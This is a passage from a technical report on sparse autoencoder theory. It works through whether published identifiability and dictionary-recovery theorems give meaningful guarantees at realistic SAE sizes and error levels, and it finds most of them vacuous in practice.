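A learned dictionary need not follow any of these curves. A single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.9 already amplifies noise more than a random dictionary does at k = 64. This amplification is real, but it affects only codes that use the pair.

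### Codes that are only nearly sparse

The bounds so far require exact zeros. *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems* (Babaie-Zadeh, Jutten and Mohimani, 2011) extends them to codes with many tiny coefficients. Suppose that a true code has at most k active atoms, and that an estimate reproduces the same x exactly but has small non-zero entries everywhere. Let α be the size of its (k + 1)th largest coefficient. If the spark exceeds 2k, the error of the estimate is at most

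(1/σ_2k + 1) · m · α.

As k grows, 1/σ_2k grows too, so the tail has to be smaller for the same guarantee. Babaie-Zadeh and colleagues suggest that this explains why recovery algorithms perform worse on less sparse codes. In the running example with a random dictionary, 1/σ_128 is at most 2.2. With that value, the bound is smaller than the code only if α is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ (own arithmetic).

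Much of that severity comes from the factor m, which allows for a million coefficients that all do as much harm as possible. But a long tail of small coefficients can do serious harm in any dictionary of this shape. For example, many codes can exactly reproduce an activation equal to a single atom. The one with the smallest sum of squares spreads over the dictionary, and its squared length, averaged over all choices of atom, is at most n/m = 0.004. So for at least one atom, a code of length 0.064 or less, with coefficients of typical size 6 × 10⁻⁵, gives the same activation as a coefficient of 1 on that atom alone (own arithmetic).

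No encoder can distinguish these two codes. If it returns the single atom, its error on the spread-out code is about 1, at least 15 times that code's length. Bourrier and colleagues prove more generally that if a matrix reduces the dimension substantially, as D does from a million to 4,096, no decoder can keep the error within a moderate multiple of the length of the code's non-sparse part. This holds even at k = 1 without noise. An SAE's own codes have exact zeros, but no encoder may be able to distinguish a true code with a million very weak features from one with a single strong feature.

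## What do theorems about learned dictionaries guarantee?

Every bound so far compares codes on one fixed dictionary. An SAE learns its dictionary, so a guarantee must show that the activations determine the atoms, up to order and scale, before it makes sense to ask how accurate the codes are.

Garfinkle and Hillar prove a theorem of this kind that holds however the dictionary is found. Let D be a dictionary with m atoms, and let each input have a k-sparse code z on it. Let D′ be a second dictionary whose own k-sparse codes z′ satisfy |Dz − D′z′| ≤ ε on every input. If ε is small enough and the codes z are varied enough, each atom of D lies close to a multiple of some atom of D′. D may be a true dictionary behind the activations, or D and D′ may come from two trained SAEs. If both SAEs reproduce an activation of length 1 to within 0.4, their reconstructions can differ by up to 0.8. The arithmetic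 below uses the more favourable value ε = 0.4, which applies if D reproduces the activations exactly.

### From shared supports to single atoms

The support of a code is the set of atoms it uses. The theorem requires a collection of supports (a hypergraph) in which each support has k atoms and each atom belongs to exactly r supports. The supports that contain a given atom must have no other atom in common, which Garfinkle and Hillar call the singleton intersection property. For k = 2, we can arrange the atoms in a circle and take each pair of neighbours as a support, so that r = 2. Each support then spans a plane, and each atom lies on the line where its two planes meet.

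The proof matches subspaces first and atoms afterwards:

1. Take all the inputs with one support S. Each of them also has a code on D′, which uses one of C(m, k) possible sets of learned atoms if D′ has m atoms too. If there are more than (k − 1) · C(m, k) such inputs, at least k of them must use the same set S′.
2. Assume that any k of the codes on S are linearly independent. The k activations from the first step then span the same subspace as the atoms of S. Each lies within ε of the span of S′, so the two subspaces nearly coincide.
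3. Do this for every support that contains a given atom. The subspaces of D meet in the line through that atom, so the matching subspaces of D′ must meet close to it.
4. A counting argument shows that those subspaces of D′ have exactly one learned atom in common, and that different atoms of D have different partners.

The third step can magnify errors. When two planes cross at a shallow angle, tilting one slightly moves their line of intersection a long way.

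Only the supports in the collection matter, so codes that use other supports need not be unique. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with k = 2 and six atoms arranged in a circle, where the collection contains each pair of neighbours. Five atoms are orthogonal, and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The first plus the third then equals the sixth minus the fifth, so this vector has two different 2-sparse codes. The theorem still applies, because the first and third atoms are not neighbours and their pair is therefore outside the collection.

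### How much error the theorem tolerates

The constants use a quantity L_s(M), which is the smallest singular value of any s columns of a matrix M, divided by √s. Let Z_S be the matrix of codes with support S, so that DZ_S contains the corresponding noiseless activations. Then

C₂ = (r + 1) · (length of the longest atom) / (1 − ξ),

C₁ = C₂ / (smallest L_k(DZ_S) over all supports S in the collection).

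The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the angles between the subspaces in the third step. It is 0 when they cross at right angles. The theorem requires

ε < L₂(D) / C₁,

and it bounds the error of each atom by C₁ε.

We can insert the best possible values for k = 64. With atoms of length 1, L₂(D) is at most 1/√2. With activations of length 1, L_k(DZ_S) is at most 1/√64, or 1/8. The smallest possible r is 2, because an intersection of supports cannot single out an atom that is in only one support. With ξ = 0, C₁ is 3 × 8 = 24 and the tolerated error is 0.707/24, or about 0.03.

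A collection with r = 2 exists for a million atoms. One example is a network of 31,250 points, each linked to 64 others, in which each of the million links is an atom and the 64 links at each point form a support. Garfinkle and Hillar also describe a cyclic design that works for any k below m, in which the supports are all runs of k consecutive atoms around a circle. Each atom belongs to k supports, which lowers the tolerated error to about 0.001. The table compares the two designs at these best values (own arithmetic).

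| | r = 2 | Cyclic design, r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supports | 31,250 | 1,000,000 |
| Tolerated ε for recovering atoms | 0.029 | 0.0014 |
| Tolerated ε for recovering codes | 0.0037 | 0.00017 |
| Inputs required | 1.5 × 10³⁰¹ | 5 × 10³⁰² |

The running example's error of 0.4 is about 14 times the limit for atoms in the first column. To meet that limit, D′ would have to leave less than 0.09% of the squared length unexplained, compared with 16% in the example. The bound on the codes is even stricter, since with equal coefficients it improves on guessing zero only if ε is below about 0.0018 (own arithmetic).

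When the theorem's hypothesis holds, its conclusion is informative. The atom error C₁ε is then below 0.707. Because the theorem allows any rescaling, this error is an upper bound on the sine of the angle between an atom and its partner, so the angle is less than 45° (own arithmetic). The theorem is vacuous for the running example because its hypothesis fails, so reinterpreting its conclusion would not help.

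Real dictionaries would not reach the values in the table. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space contain directions with a cosine of about 0.25 between them, which raises ξ and reduces the first limit to about 0.02. Ordinary SAE codes also cannot achieve the value of 1/8 for L_k, because it requires the 64 activations on a support to be orthogonal to one another. If the atoms of the support are orthogonal too, so are the codes. Non-negative codes can be orthogonal only if no two of them use the same atom, so each of the 64 inputs would have a single active atom (own arithmetic).

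For inputs with one active atom, Garfinkle and Hillar give a better constant and show that the condition cannot be relaxed. For an orthonormal D, the tolerated error is 0.707. A rival dictionary that replaces two atoms with a single one halfway between them has an error of exactly 0.707 on both corresponding inputs. An error of 0.4 would therefore be within the limit at k = 1, but at k = 2 the general formula gives a limit of 0.17 (own arithmetic).

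### How many inputs the theorem needs

The first step of the proof requires more than 63 · C(1,000,000, 64) inputs on each support, which is about 5 × 10²⁹⁶. Google trained its million-atom SAEs for Gemma 2 on 16 billion tokens.

This requirement also makes the error condition much stricter. L_k(DZ_S) is a minimum over all sets of 64 inputs with support S, and among so many inputs some sets are almost linearly dependent. Any 62 of the inputs leave two dimensions of the 64-dimensional subspace uncovered, and each remaining input has a component along some line in that plane. With 5 × 10²⁹⁶ lines in a plane, two must lie within an angle of about 10⁻²⁹⁶ of each other. Some combination of those two inputs nearly cancels in the plane, and the 62 others can cancel the rest. L_k is therefore below 10⁻²⁹⁷, and the tolerated error is about 10⁻²⁹⁸ instead of 0.03. At k = 64 and a million atoms, the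 theorem's two conditions rule out any measurable error, whatever the dictionary (own arithmetic).

This is a weakness of the proof. It doesn't control which 64 inputs the pigeonhole step produces, so the constant has to hold for the worst set of 64, even though most sets are much better conditioned.

Garfinkle and Hillar do not consider the sample condition realistic. They note that the proof still has some probability of working with fewer inputs, as in the birthday paradox, where 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. In their simulations with small hypergraphs, the probability of success approached 1 once the number of inputs passed a small fraction of the number that guarantees it. For the running example, that fraction would have to be about 10⁻²⁹¹ to reduce the requirement to 16 billion inputs.

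If the learned codes for one support were spread evenly over all possible sets of 64 atoms, it would still take about 10²⁹² inputs before 64 of them shared a set by chance. This number falls substantially only if D′ encodes similar inputs consistently. If all inputs with the same support on D also had the same support on D′, 64 inputs per support would suffice, or two million in all (own arithmetic). Garfinkle and Hillar similarly say that a polynomial amount of data is enough if k is fixed or if the learned codes use only polynomially many supports. For fixed k = 64, however, the polynomial has degree 65.

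Their second reservation is that the theorem allows for the most harmful error on every input, while they expect random noise in high dimensions to do much less damage. That expectation applies only partly to an SAE's error, since Engels and colleagues found that much of it is predictable from the activation.

Another theorem does not assume that every learned code is k-sparse. It covers dictionaries that minimise the total number of active atoms over the dataset, which is closer to SAEs trained for a target average sparsity. With r = 2, the theorem requires about 129 times as many inputs as before (own arithmetic).

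Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that, with enough data, almost every choice of dictionary and codes has a stable representation. "Stable" here means only that some positive error is tolerable. Like the spark result in the first section, the theorem gives no lower bound on the tolerable error.

### When the learned dictionary has the wrong size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the learned dictionary will rarely have exactly m atoms. The theorem first shows that if the dictionary has m′ < m atoms, its error on some input must be at least L₂(D)/C₁. An error of 0.4 is compatible with this, so the SAE could simply be too small.

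If m′ exceeds m, the theorem guarantees only some of the atoms. It requires m′(r − 1) < mr, and then at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

atoms of D have partners in D′. With r = 2, each surplus atom reduces the guarantee by one. For example, if the true dictionary has 900,000 atoms and the learned one has a million, at least 800,000 true atoms have partners. With the cyclic design and k = 64, each surplus atom costs 63, so the guarantee disappears once the learned dictionary is about 1.6% too large (own arithmetic). Atoms that no code uses, such as the dead atoms of an SAE, don't count as surplus.

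### A local minimum near the true dictionary

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem doesn't give a method for finding a suitable D′. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) study an objective similar to the one used for many SAEs. The objective is half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, averaged over the samples. It is minimised over both the codes and a dictionary of unit-length atoms. They prove that under certain conditions this objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary.

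These theorems assume that activations come from a random model in which each input uses k atoms drawn uniformly at random, with coefficients whose signs are uncorrelated. The noise is equally strong in all directions, uncorrelated with the coefficients, and bounded in length. SAE codes violate the sign condition whenever k is at least 2, because their non-negative coefficients always have the same sign.

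The proof uses a sphere of radius r around the true dictionary, where distance is the square root of the summed squared errors of all atoms. If the objective is higher everywhere on the sphere than at its centre, it has a local minimum inside. The penalty shifts this minimum away from the true dictionary, so r must be larger than C_min · λ̄, where λ̄ is λ divided by the mean absolute size of the active coefficients. But r must also be smaller than C_max · λ̄, because the proof's formula for the objective holds only while the best code has the right active atoms and signs. The theorem therefore applies only if C_min is below C_max.

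Write ‖D‖ for the largest singular value of D and F for the square root of the summed squared cosines over all ordered pairs of atoms. The condition C_min < C_max then amounts to

84 · (‖D‖ + 1) · (k/m) · F / (1 − 2μ₁(k)) < q,

where μ₁(k) is the cumulative coherence and q is a measure of how unequal the coefficients are, which never exceeds 1. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, ‖D‖ is at least 15.6, and the Welch derivation shows that F is at least 15,600. The left-hand side is therefore at least 22k. It exceeds 1 even for a single active atom, and at k = 64 it is about 1,400. The table gives the theorem's main conditions for the best conceivable dictionary of this size (own arithmetic).

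| Condition | In the running example |
|---|---|
| μ₁(k) ≤ 1/4 | fails for every k above 16 |
| k ≤ m / (16(‖D‖ + 1)²) | can hold up to k = 226 |
| C_min < C_max | fails for every k |
| Noise below a quarter of the smallest active coefficient | limit 0.03, actual error 0.4 |

A random dictionary satisfies the first condition only up to k = 2, and a learned dictionary with any cosine above 1/4 does not satisfy it at all (own arithmetic).

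Gribonval and colleagues describe their theorem as limited to dictionaries with at most about n² atoms, and suspect that this limit comes from their use of coherence. For n = 4,096, n² is nearly 17 million, but the factor of 84 in the condition rules out a dictionary of a million atoms. The condition allows at most about 4,700 atoms at k = 1, and no more than 4,096 at k = 64. If the dictionary consists of 4,096 orthogonal atoms, C_min is zero and the theorem covers k up to exactly 64. The paper mentions image patches with 64 dimensions and 256 atoms as a practical case within the n² limit, but the explicit constants exclude that case too, even at k = 1 (own arithmetic).

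The noise limit is close to the 0.03 from Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, and both shrink in proportion to 1/√k. In Gribonval and colleagues' proof, the limit shrinks because the noise must not hide the weakest active atom. When a code of fixed Euclidean length has 64 active atoms, the weakest atom's coefficient is at most an eighth of that length.

If all the conditions held, at k = 64 the radius r would be below 0.009 for the whole dictionary, so a typical atom among the million would be off by less than 0.00001. But the theorem guarantees only that a local minimum exists within that radius. Other local minima could be lower, and training might not reach this one.

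With finite data, the number of inputs must exceed an unstated constant times nm³. In the running example, nm³ is 4 × 10²¹, 250 billion times as many as 16 billion tokens. For the Pythia-160M SAE, it is 5 × 10¹³, about 100,000 times the number of training tokens. The theorem also allows some outliers that don't follow the sparse model, but it sets two limits on them. At k = 64, one limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total squared length, and the other is no looser (own arithmetic).

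Gribonval and colleagues also compare earlier results, some of which need far fewer inputs but cover smaller k. An algorithm by Arora and colleagues allows noise and would need about 6 × 10¹⁰ inputs at k = 64, but k can be at most about 8 even with the smallest possible coherence. One by Agarwal and colleagues needs only about 2 × 10⁷ inputs, but it requires noiseless data and k of at most about 5. These figures are own arithmetic with every unstated constant set to 1, so they show only rough proportions.

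Some intermediate steps in Gribonval and colleagues' proof use only restricted isometry and could allow larger k and more atoms, but the researchers left this extension to future work.

### Recovery proofs for sparse autoencoders

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 analyse SAEs themselves, with non-negative codes and a single-pass encoder. Their models are closer to practice in these respects, but the papers generally assume zero noise.

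*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Each true feature is active independently, with the same small probability. The paper proves that the SAE recovers the true features in the limit where this probability goes to zero, so that almost every non-zero input has a single active feature. It also finds that recovery generally fails outside this limit, even with the correct atoms. In one example, three atoms 120° apart in a plane have coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The single-pass encoder is partly responsible. Because the three atoms add up to zero, the coefficients 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation exactly, whereas the SAE's coefficients leave a quarter of its squared length unexplained (own arithmetic).

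Their recovery theorem also requires the cosine between any two atoms to be zero or negative. At most 2n non-zero vectors in n dimensions can satisfy this (a classical result in geometry). For n = 4,096 the limit is 8,192 atoms, so the theorem cannot apply to the running example at any sparsity. It also excludes the Pythia and Qwen SAEs from the second section, all of which have more than 2n atoms (own arithmetic).

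Tang and colleagues replace the condition on the signs of the cosines with a limit on their size, but they rely on the same extreme sparsity. If S is the probability that a feature is inactive, their loss has a main term proportional to 1 − S, from inputs with one active feature, and a remainder of order (1 − S)². They consider the remainder negligible in real networks because S is close to 1. However, with m features, the remainder is negligible only if the expected number of active features, m(1 − S), is small. In the running example, S is 0.999936 and m is a million, so an average input has 64 active features. If features are active independently, only about one input in 10²⁶ has fewer than two (own arithmetic), so the remainder is almost the entire loss.

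Meeting their condition for a near-optimal SAE also guarantees less about the true features than recovering them would. The condition requires the SAE to reconstruct each feature perfectly when that feature is active alone. A ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty can do this whatever the true features are, because 2n atoms, one in each direction along each coordinate axis, can reproduce every activation exactly (own arithmetic). A TopK encoder with small k rules out this particular solution.

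Even when the best solution is the right one, training may not find it. Tang and colleagues construct a case with two features and two atoms in which one atom responds to both features and the other is dead. No small change to the weights reduces the loss, so gradient descent stays at this solution. They identify this with feature absorption, in which one SAE atom takes over several distinct features.

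In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) study a training algorithm that adjusts the bias of each SAE neuron so that it is active on few inputs but does not die. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the true features when the data follow their model, and believe it is the first SAE training algorithm with such a guarantee. Their data model allows more features than dimensions and several active features at once, with non-negative coefficients. But it treats each activation as an exact k-sparse combination, with no noise, so the guarantee gives no factor by which to multiply an error of 0.4. They also tested a more practical variant, Group Bias Adaptation, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Those experiments do not depend on the data model's assumptions, but they cannot show whether the variant recovers the true features, because no true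 dictionary is known.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, avoids assumptions about where the data come from. He penalizes the sum of the coefficients, allows any non-negative code, and derives a condition that every local optimum must satisfy. The condition relates the angles between atoms to when they are active. For each atom, it uses only the inputs on which that atom is inactive. On those inputs, every other feature's coefficient is rescaled by subtracting its overall mean and dividing by the magnitude of the lowest value this gives. The negatives of the cosines between the chosen atom and all the atoms must then form a weighted average of these rescaled codes.

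Under this condition, an optimal dictionary cannot have separate atoms for a broad feature and a narrower one that is active only when the broad one is. One of Dorrell's examples is text in the base64 encoding, with a narrower feature for the parts that encode ASCII characters. Whenever the base64 feature is inactive, the narrower one is too, so the narrower feature's rescaled value is always −1 in those cases. The cosine between the two atoms would then have to be 1, making them the same atom (own arithmetic).

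The penalty is the reason. Suppose the two true atoms are orthogonal and both have coefficient 1 on some input. The penalty is then proportional to 2. A single atom halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction (own arithmetic). Dorrell uses the condition to explain why larger SAEs split broad features into narrower ones.

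These conditions are necessary for an optimum but do not guarantee recovery, and they contain no stability constant. They do limit what a recovery theorem could prove. If a language model's true features form such hierarchies, the true dictionary with its true codes is not a local optimum of this objective, no matter how much data there is or how small the noise is. Gribonval and colleagues' model excludes this case by drawing the active atoms uniformly at random, and Cui and colleagues' model does so by making the features independent.

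## Do conditions checked only on observed data rescue the guarantee?

The worst-case theorems must cover every set of 2k atoms, although hardly any of these sets matter for real inputs. Nelson and colleagues therefore require isometry only on sets of atoms that real inputs activate. They estimate from samples how far a trained SAE violates this condition and add a training penalty that reduces the violation. Their theorem about pairs of separately trained SAEs depends on this condition.

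### Fewer sets of atoms

Take any two inputs, and let S and S′ be the supports of their codes. A dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) at level δ if, whichever two inputs we choose, every code v that uses only atoms from S and S′ satisfies

(1 − δ)|v|² ≤ |Dv|² ≤ (1 + δ)|v|².

The condition applies to unions of supports because the difference between two codes can involve atoms from both. Ordinary restricted isometry imposes the same inequality on every set of 2k atoms.

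*Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) describes an earlier condition of this type, for signals whose supports follow a known structure. The number of dimensions a random matrix needs then depends on the logarithm of the number of permitted supports, so excluding most supports in advance can save many dimensions.

In the running example, checking only observed supports would reduce the number of sets to check by enough to matter. The 16 billion training tokens of Google's million-atom SAEs give at most 1.3 × 10²⁰ pairs of supports, compared with 2.6 × 10⁵⁵² sets of 128 atoms. If the supports were fixed first and the dictionary then drawn at random, the smallest singular value over the unions of these pairs would be about 0.67 or more, by the standard tail estimate. The two-code inequality would then keep two codes within 1.2 of each other, which is less than the distance of 1.3 between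 codes that share no feature. Over all sets of 128 atoms, the smallest singular value is at most 0.60, which leaves the bound uninformative (own arithmetic).

That calculation requires the supports to be independent of the dictionary, which they are not in a trained SAE. The encoder picks atoms by how well they line up with the activation, and training adjusts the atoms and the encoder together. The condition therefore has to be measured.

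aRIP also relaxes ordinary isometry less than it might seem. If one atom is active on some input and another atom on some other input, the union of the two supports contains both. Every pair of live atoms is therefore covered, and δ is at least the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, a fact that Nelson and colleagues use in their proof. One near-duplicate pair with a cosine of 0.9 still forces δ up to 0.9. Only sets of three or more atoms can escape the condition.

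### An average over eigenvalues

For a set S of atoms, let G be their Gram matrix and λ₁, λ₂, … its eigenvalues, which average 1. aRIP requires all of them to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Nelson and colleagues measure the mean squared deviation instead:

R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ(λᵢ − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of atoms in S and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This quantity doesn't require computing the eigenvalues. If g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average of |Gg|²/|S| is tr(G²)/|S|, and the paper reports that a single draw of g is enough. The estimate is therefore cheap enough to serve as a penalty at every training step.

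Evaluating R on the unions from all pairs of inputs would take too much computation. Nelson and colleagues instead take one input, rank the encoder's outputs by absolute size before the non-linearity sets most of them to zero, and let S be the top 2k atoms. Roughly half of these are the input's own active atoms. The rest are the atoms with the next-largest outputs, which tend to point in similar directions because the encoder is nearly linear. The rule therefore tests for overlap where it is most likely to cause trouble. By contrast, the coherence penalty of Miller and colleagues applies to randomly drawn atoms, which seldom include near-duplicates of each other.

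On Pythia-160M, with n = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40, R averaged 0.183 both for an ordinary TopK SAE and for a version that allows negative coefficients. Adding the penalty to the second version lowered R to 0.114, while the unexplained fraction rose only from 17.7% to 17.9%.

R equals 79 times the mean squared cosine among the 80 atoms, so random atoms in 768 dimensions give an R of about 0.103. The ordinary SAE's competing atoms overlap more than random ones, with a typical cosine of 0.048 instead of 0.036, and the penalty removes most of the excess overlap (own arithmetic).

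A lower R does not always mean a more accurate dictionary. In one synthetic test, Nelson and colleagues generated data from clustered atoms. The penalty reduced R from 0.229 to 0.095, but the SAE with the lowest error, which left 4% unexplained, had an R of 0.230. If the true atoms overlap, a penalty on overlap can push the learned atoms away from them.

R also does not determine δ. The largest squared deviation is at least the mean, so δ is at least √R, which is 0.43 for the ordinary SAE and 0.34 with the penalty. These lower bounds assume that the sampled sets are unions of observed supports, but the runners-up may never be active together on any input. R gives no useful upper bound on δ. If the atoms are linearly dependent, at least one eigenvalue is zero and δ is at least 1, yet a single zero eigenvalue adds only about 1/80 to R. An R of 0.114 is compatible with eight zero eigenvalues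 out of 80, and an R of 0.183 with twelve (own arithmetic).

R alone can rule out a zero eigenvalue only if it is below 1/79, or about 0.013. The Welch derivation gives an average R of at least 0.084 over all sets of 80 atoms, for any dictionary of this shape (own arithmetic). Averaging over inputs also makes bad sets harder to detect. A pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.02 to R on sets that contain both, but if only one input in a thousand produces such a set, the reported average rises by just 0.00002.

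### Does training already separate co-active atoms?

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a reason SAEs might partly satisfy the condition without a penalty. They define the effective interference between two atoms as the product of their cosine, how often both are active, and the average product of their coefficients when both are active. Two atoms that are never active together have zero interference, even if their directions are similar.

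They then consider an SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. On a support S, its code is z = D_Sᵀx, where D_S contains the active atoms. If this code also fits x as well as any code on S can, the residual is orthogonal to the active atoms, so D_Sᵀx = D_SᵀD_S z. Combining the two equations gives

(D_SᵀD_S − I)z = 0.

If the codes observed on S span all k dimensions, D_SᵀD_S must be the identity matrix, so the active atoms are orthogonal to one another. Training such an SAE would therefore push two atoms toward orthogonality only if they are active together.

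The argument applies to single supports, but aRIP concerns unions of two supports. It therefore gives no reason for training to separate near-duplicate atoms that never occur together, although both enter aRIP. Practical SAEs also usually have biases and a separate encoder, and Costa and Tolooshams find that these can accommodate overlap without removing it. The ordinary Pythia SAE has an R of 0.183, well above the value for random directions, so it also shows little sign that training separates an input's active atoms from their runners-up.

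### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues' theorem compares two SAEs with dictionaries D and D′ and codes z and z′. The proof follows the same route as Garfinkle and Hillar's, from subspaces to single atoms. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Both SAEs satisfy aRIP at the same level δ, which is below 1.
- Each atom is the only one shared by some two observed supports.
- On each observed support, the codes are spread over a region of positive volume.
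- Both SAEs reconstruct every input to within ε, apart from a set of probability zero.

The third assumption supplies a diversity constant ζ. The proof chooses k inputs with the same support and puts their codes side by side in a k × k matrix, whose smallest singular value must be at least ζ. Now let

α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

The theorem requires ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4. It then gives a single matching of atoms, up to sign, under which each matched pair is at most 2ρ apart. After the same matching, the two codes of an input differ by at most

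2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ),

where B is the greatest length of an activation. Solving the requirement for ε gives the largest error that the theorem tolerates:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ) / (8√k (1 + 2/α)).

The table uses the Pythia measurements, with δ set to √R, the lowest value the estimate allows. The arithmetic is this report's own, except for R. The multistep encoder is the five-step one from the synthetic tests.

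| SAE on Pythia-160M | R | δ at least | Tolerated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.43 | 0.0032 ζ | 0.41 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.183 | 0.43 | 0.0032 ζ | 0.42 |
| Same, with penalty | 0.114 | 0.34 | 0.0039 ζ | 0.42 |
| Same, with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.132 | 0.36 | 0.0037 ζ | 0.38 |

The diversity constant ζ cannot be large enough to make up the difference. The smallest singular value of a matrix is never larger than the length of any column, so ζ is at most the length of a code. Under the theorem's conditions, a code for an activation of length 1 has length at most about 1.9, so the actual errors are at least about sixty times too large. With a code length of 0.91, the value from the usual simplifications, they are more than a hundred times too large (own arithmetic).

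Even that requires the chosen codes to be orthogonal to one another. If 40 codes of equal length point in random directions, the smallest singular value of their matrix is typically about one seventieth of a code's length, and the tolerated error falls to around 0.00004. Better conditioning would help only slightly. With δ = 0, the tolerated error would be 0.0066 ζ on Pythia and 0.0052 ζ in the running example (own arithmetic).

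If the ordinary SAE's actual error (ζ = 0.91) is inserted anyway, the bound on the distance between matched atoms is 52, which excludes nothing because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. If the error did meet the requirement, the bound would be informative for atoms, since matched atoms would lie within about 22° of each other. The bound on the codes could still be as large as 4.2 at the maximum permitted error, and the error would have to be about a third of that maximum before the bound excluded codes with no common feature (own arithmetic).

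### What the Lean check changed

The first version of the proof included the claim that inputs sharing a support in the first SAE must also share one in the second. It first showed that if k diverse inputs all lie close to one subspace of the second SAE, that subspace nearly coincides with the matching subspace of the first. It then applied this result separately to each of several subspaces, even though only some of the inputs were known to lie near each one.

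In a revised version, Nelson and colleagues checked much of the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. They replaced the faulty step, strengthened the diversity assumption and changed the condition on ε. The new proof needs only some batch of k diverse inputs that share a support in each SAE.

The proof finds such a batch with a volume argument. The second SAE has at most C(m, k) possible supports, so at least one of them covers at least 1/C(m, k) of the volume of the region of codes on S. A part that small can be a very thin slab, in which any k codes are almost linearly dependent. The proof's value of ζ therefore contains the factor 1/C(m, k) raised to the power k. For the Pythia SAE, C(4,096, 40) is about 3 × 10⁹⁶, so this factor alone is about 10⁻³⁸⁶⁰, and the tolerated error is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ (own arithmetic).

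A sharper estimate could remove the power of k, but a slab with 1/C(m, k) of the volume would still reduce ζ to about 10⁻⁹⁶ (own arithmetic). As with Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, if the second SAE encoded similar inputs consistently, the numbers would be far better, but the theorem does not assume this.

The formal check covers the atom and code bounds once a suitable batch is available, but not the volume argument or the step from a probability distribution to the conditions that Lean uses. It also showed that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary for these bounds, one of which was that each code is the least-squares fit on its support.

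Nelson and colleagues mainly conclude that, with δ, k and the data distribution fixed, the differences between atoms and between codes tend to zero as ε does. The explicit bounds support this, since both shrink in proportion to ε once the error is small enough. In the abstract, they go further and write that learned dictionaries satisfy the approximate isometry condition, "rendering the corresponding sparse codes in those models near-identifiable". The theorem does not support that statement at errors around 0.4. The experiments can still show that the penalty helps in practice, although on Pythia it lowered the agreement between separately trained SAEs on which features were active.

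The paper acknowledges that it cannot claim to recover the process that generated the data, or that its guarantee extends beyond the training distribution. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call agreement between training runs statistical identifiability and agreement with an unobserved truth structural identifiability. The theorem concerns only statistical identifiability.

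As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, aRIP does not avoid the computational hardness of certifying ordinary isometry, because checking the observed supports leaves all other sets of atoms unchecked.

### One dictionary, two encoders

Nelson and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem, which explains why a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For any k of at least 2, with k ≤ n and k + 2 ≤ m, they construct a dictionary for which the codes are ambiguous:

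1. The first k atoms point along k perpendicular axes.
2. Two more atoms lie in the plane of the last two axes, each tilted from one axis towards the other.
3. All remaining atoms lie somewhere in the space spanned by the first k.

The two axes span the plane in the second step, and so do the two tilted atoms. Any reconstruction can therefore use either pair, with the other k − 2 active atoms unchanged. Every continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms thus has an alternative, also continuous and using at most k atoms, with the same reconstruction error. If any reconstruction has a component in the plane, the two encoders activate different atoms on at least one input. For example, if the tilted atoms lie at 27° and 63°, a unit vector at 45° has coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71 on the axes, or 0.53 and 0.53 on the tilted atoms (own arithmetic). All four coefficients are positive, so requiring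 positive coefficients does not remove the ambiguity.

The theorem shows that a bad dictionary exists, but it doesn't show that training tends to find one. All the atoms in the construction lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so on Pythia an SAE with this dictionary could reproduce only 40 of the 768 dimensions. Nelson and colleagues describe the result as well known in sparse coding.

The construction also exposes a weakness of checking only observed supports. Suppose the two tilted atoms are each about 6° from an axis, so their cosine is 0.2. An encoder that always uses the axes satisfies aRIP with δ = 0, and one that always uses the tilted atoms satisfies it with δ = 0.2. Both have the same dictionary and the same reconstructions, but they differ on two features (own arithmetic). The identifiability theorem excludes this case only because it requires every atom to be in use. On its own, aRIP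 depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary, and a competing explanation can have supports that the encoder never uses.

### Measuring the smallest singular value

Much of the loss comes from comparing two dictionaries. In the theorem's bound on the codes, the term 2ε/√(1 − δ) is the two-code inequality with √(1 − δ) in place of σ_2k, and the other term accounts for the difference between the dictionaries. If both codes use the same SAE's dictionary, the second term, ζ and the strict limit on ε all disappear. The bound then covers any two codes of an activation, provided both codes' supports occur in the data.

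If δ were as low as √R allows, this bound would be 1.08 for the ordinary Pythia SAE and 1.04 for the one with the penalty. Both values are larger than the code's length of about 0.91 but smaller than the distance of about 1.3 between codes that share no features. The bound would therefore rule out complete disagreement, which the dictionary theorem cannot do at this error (own arithmetic).

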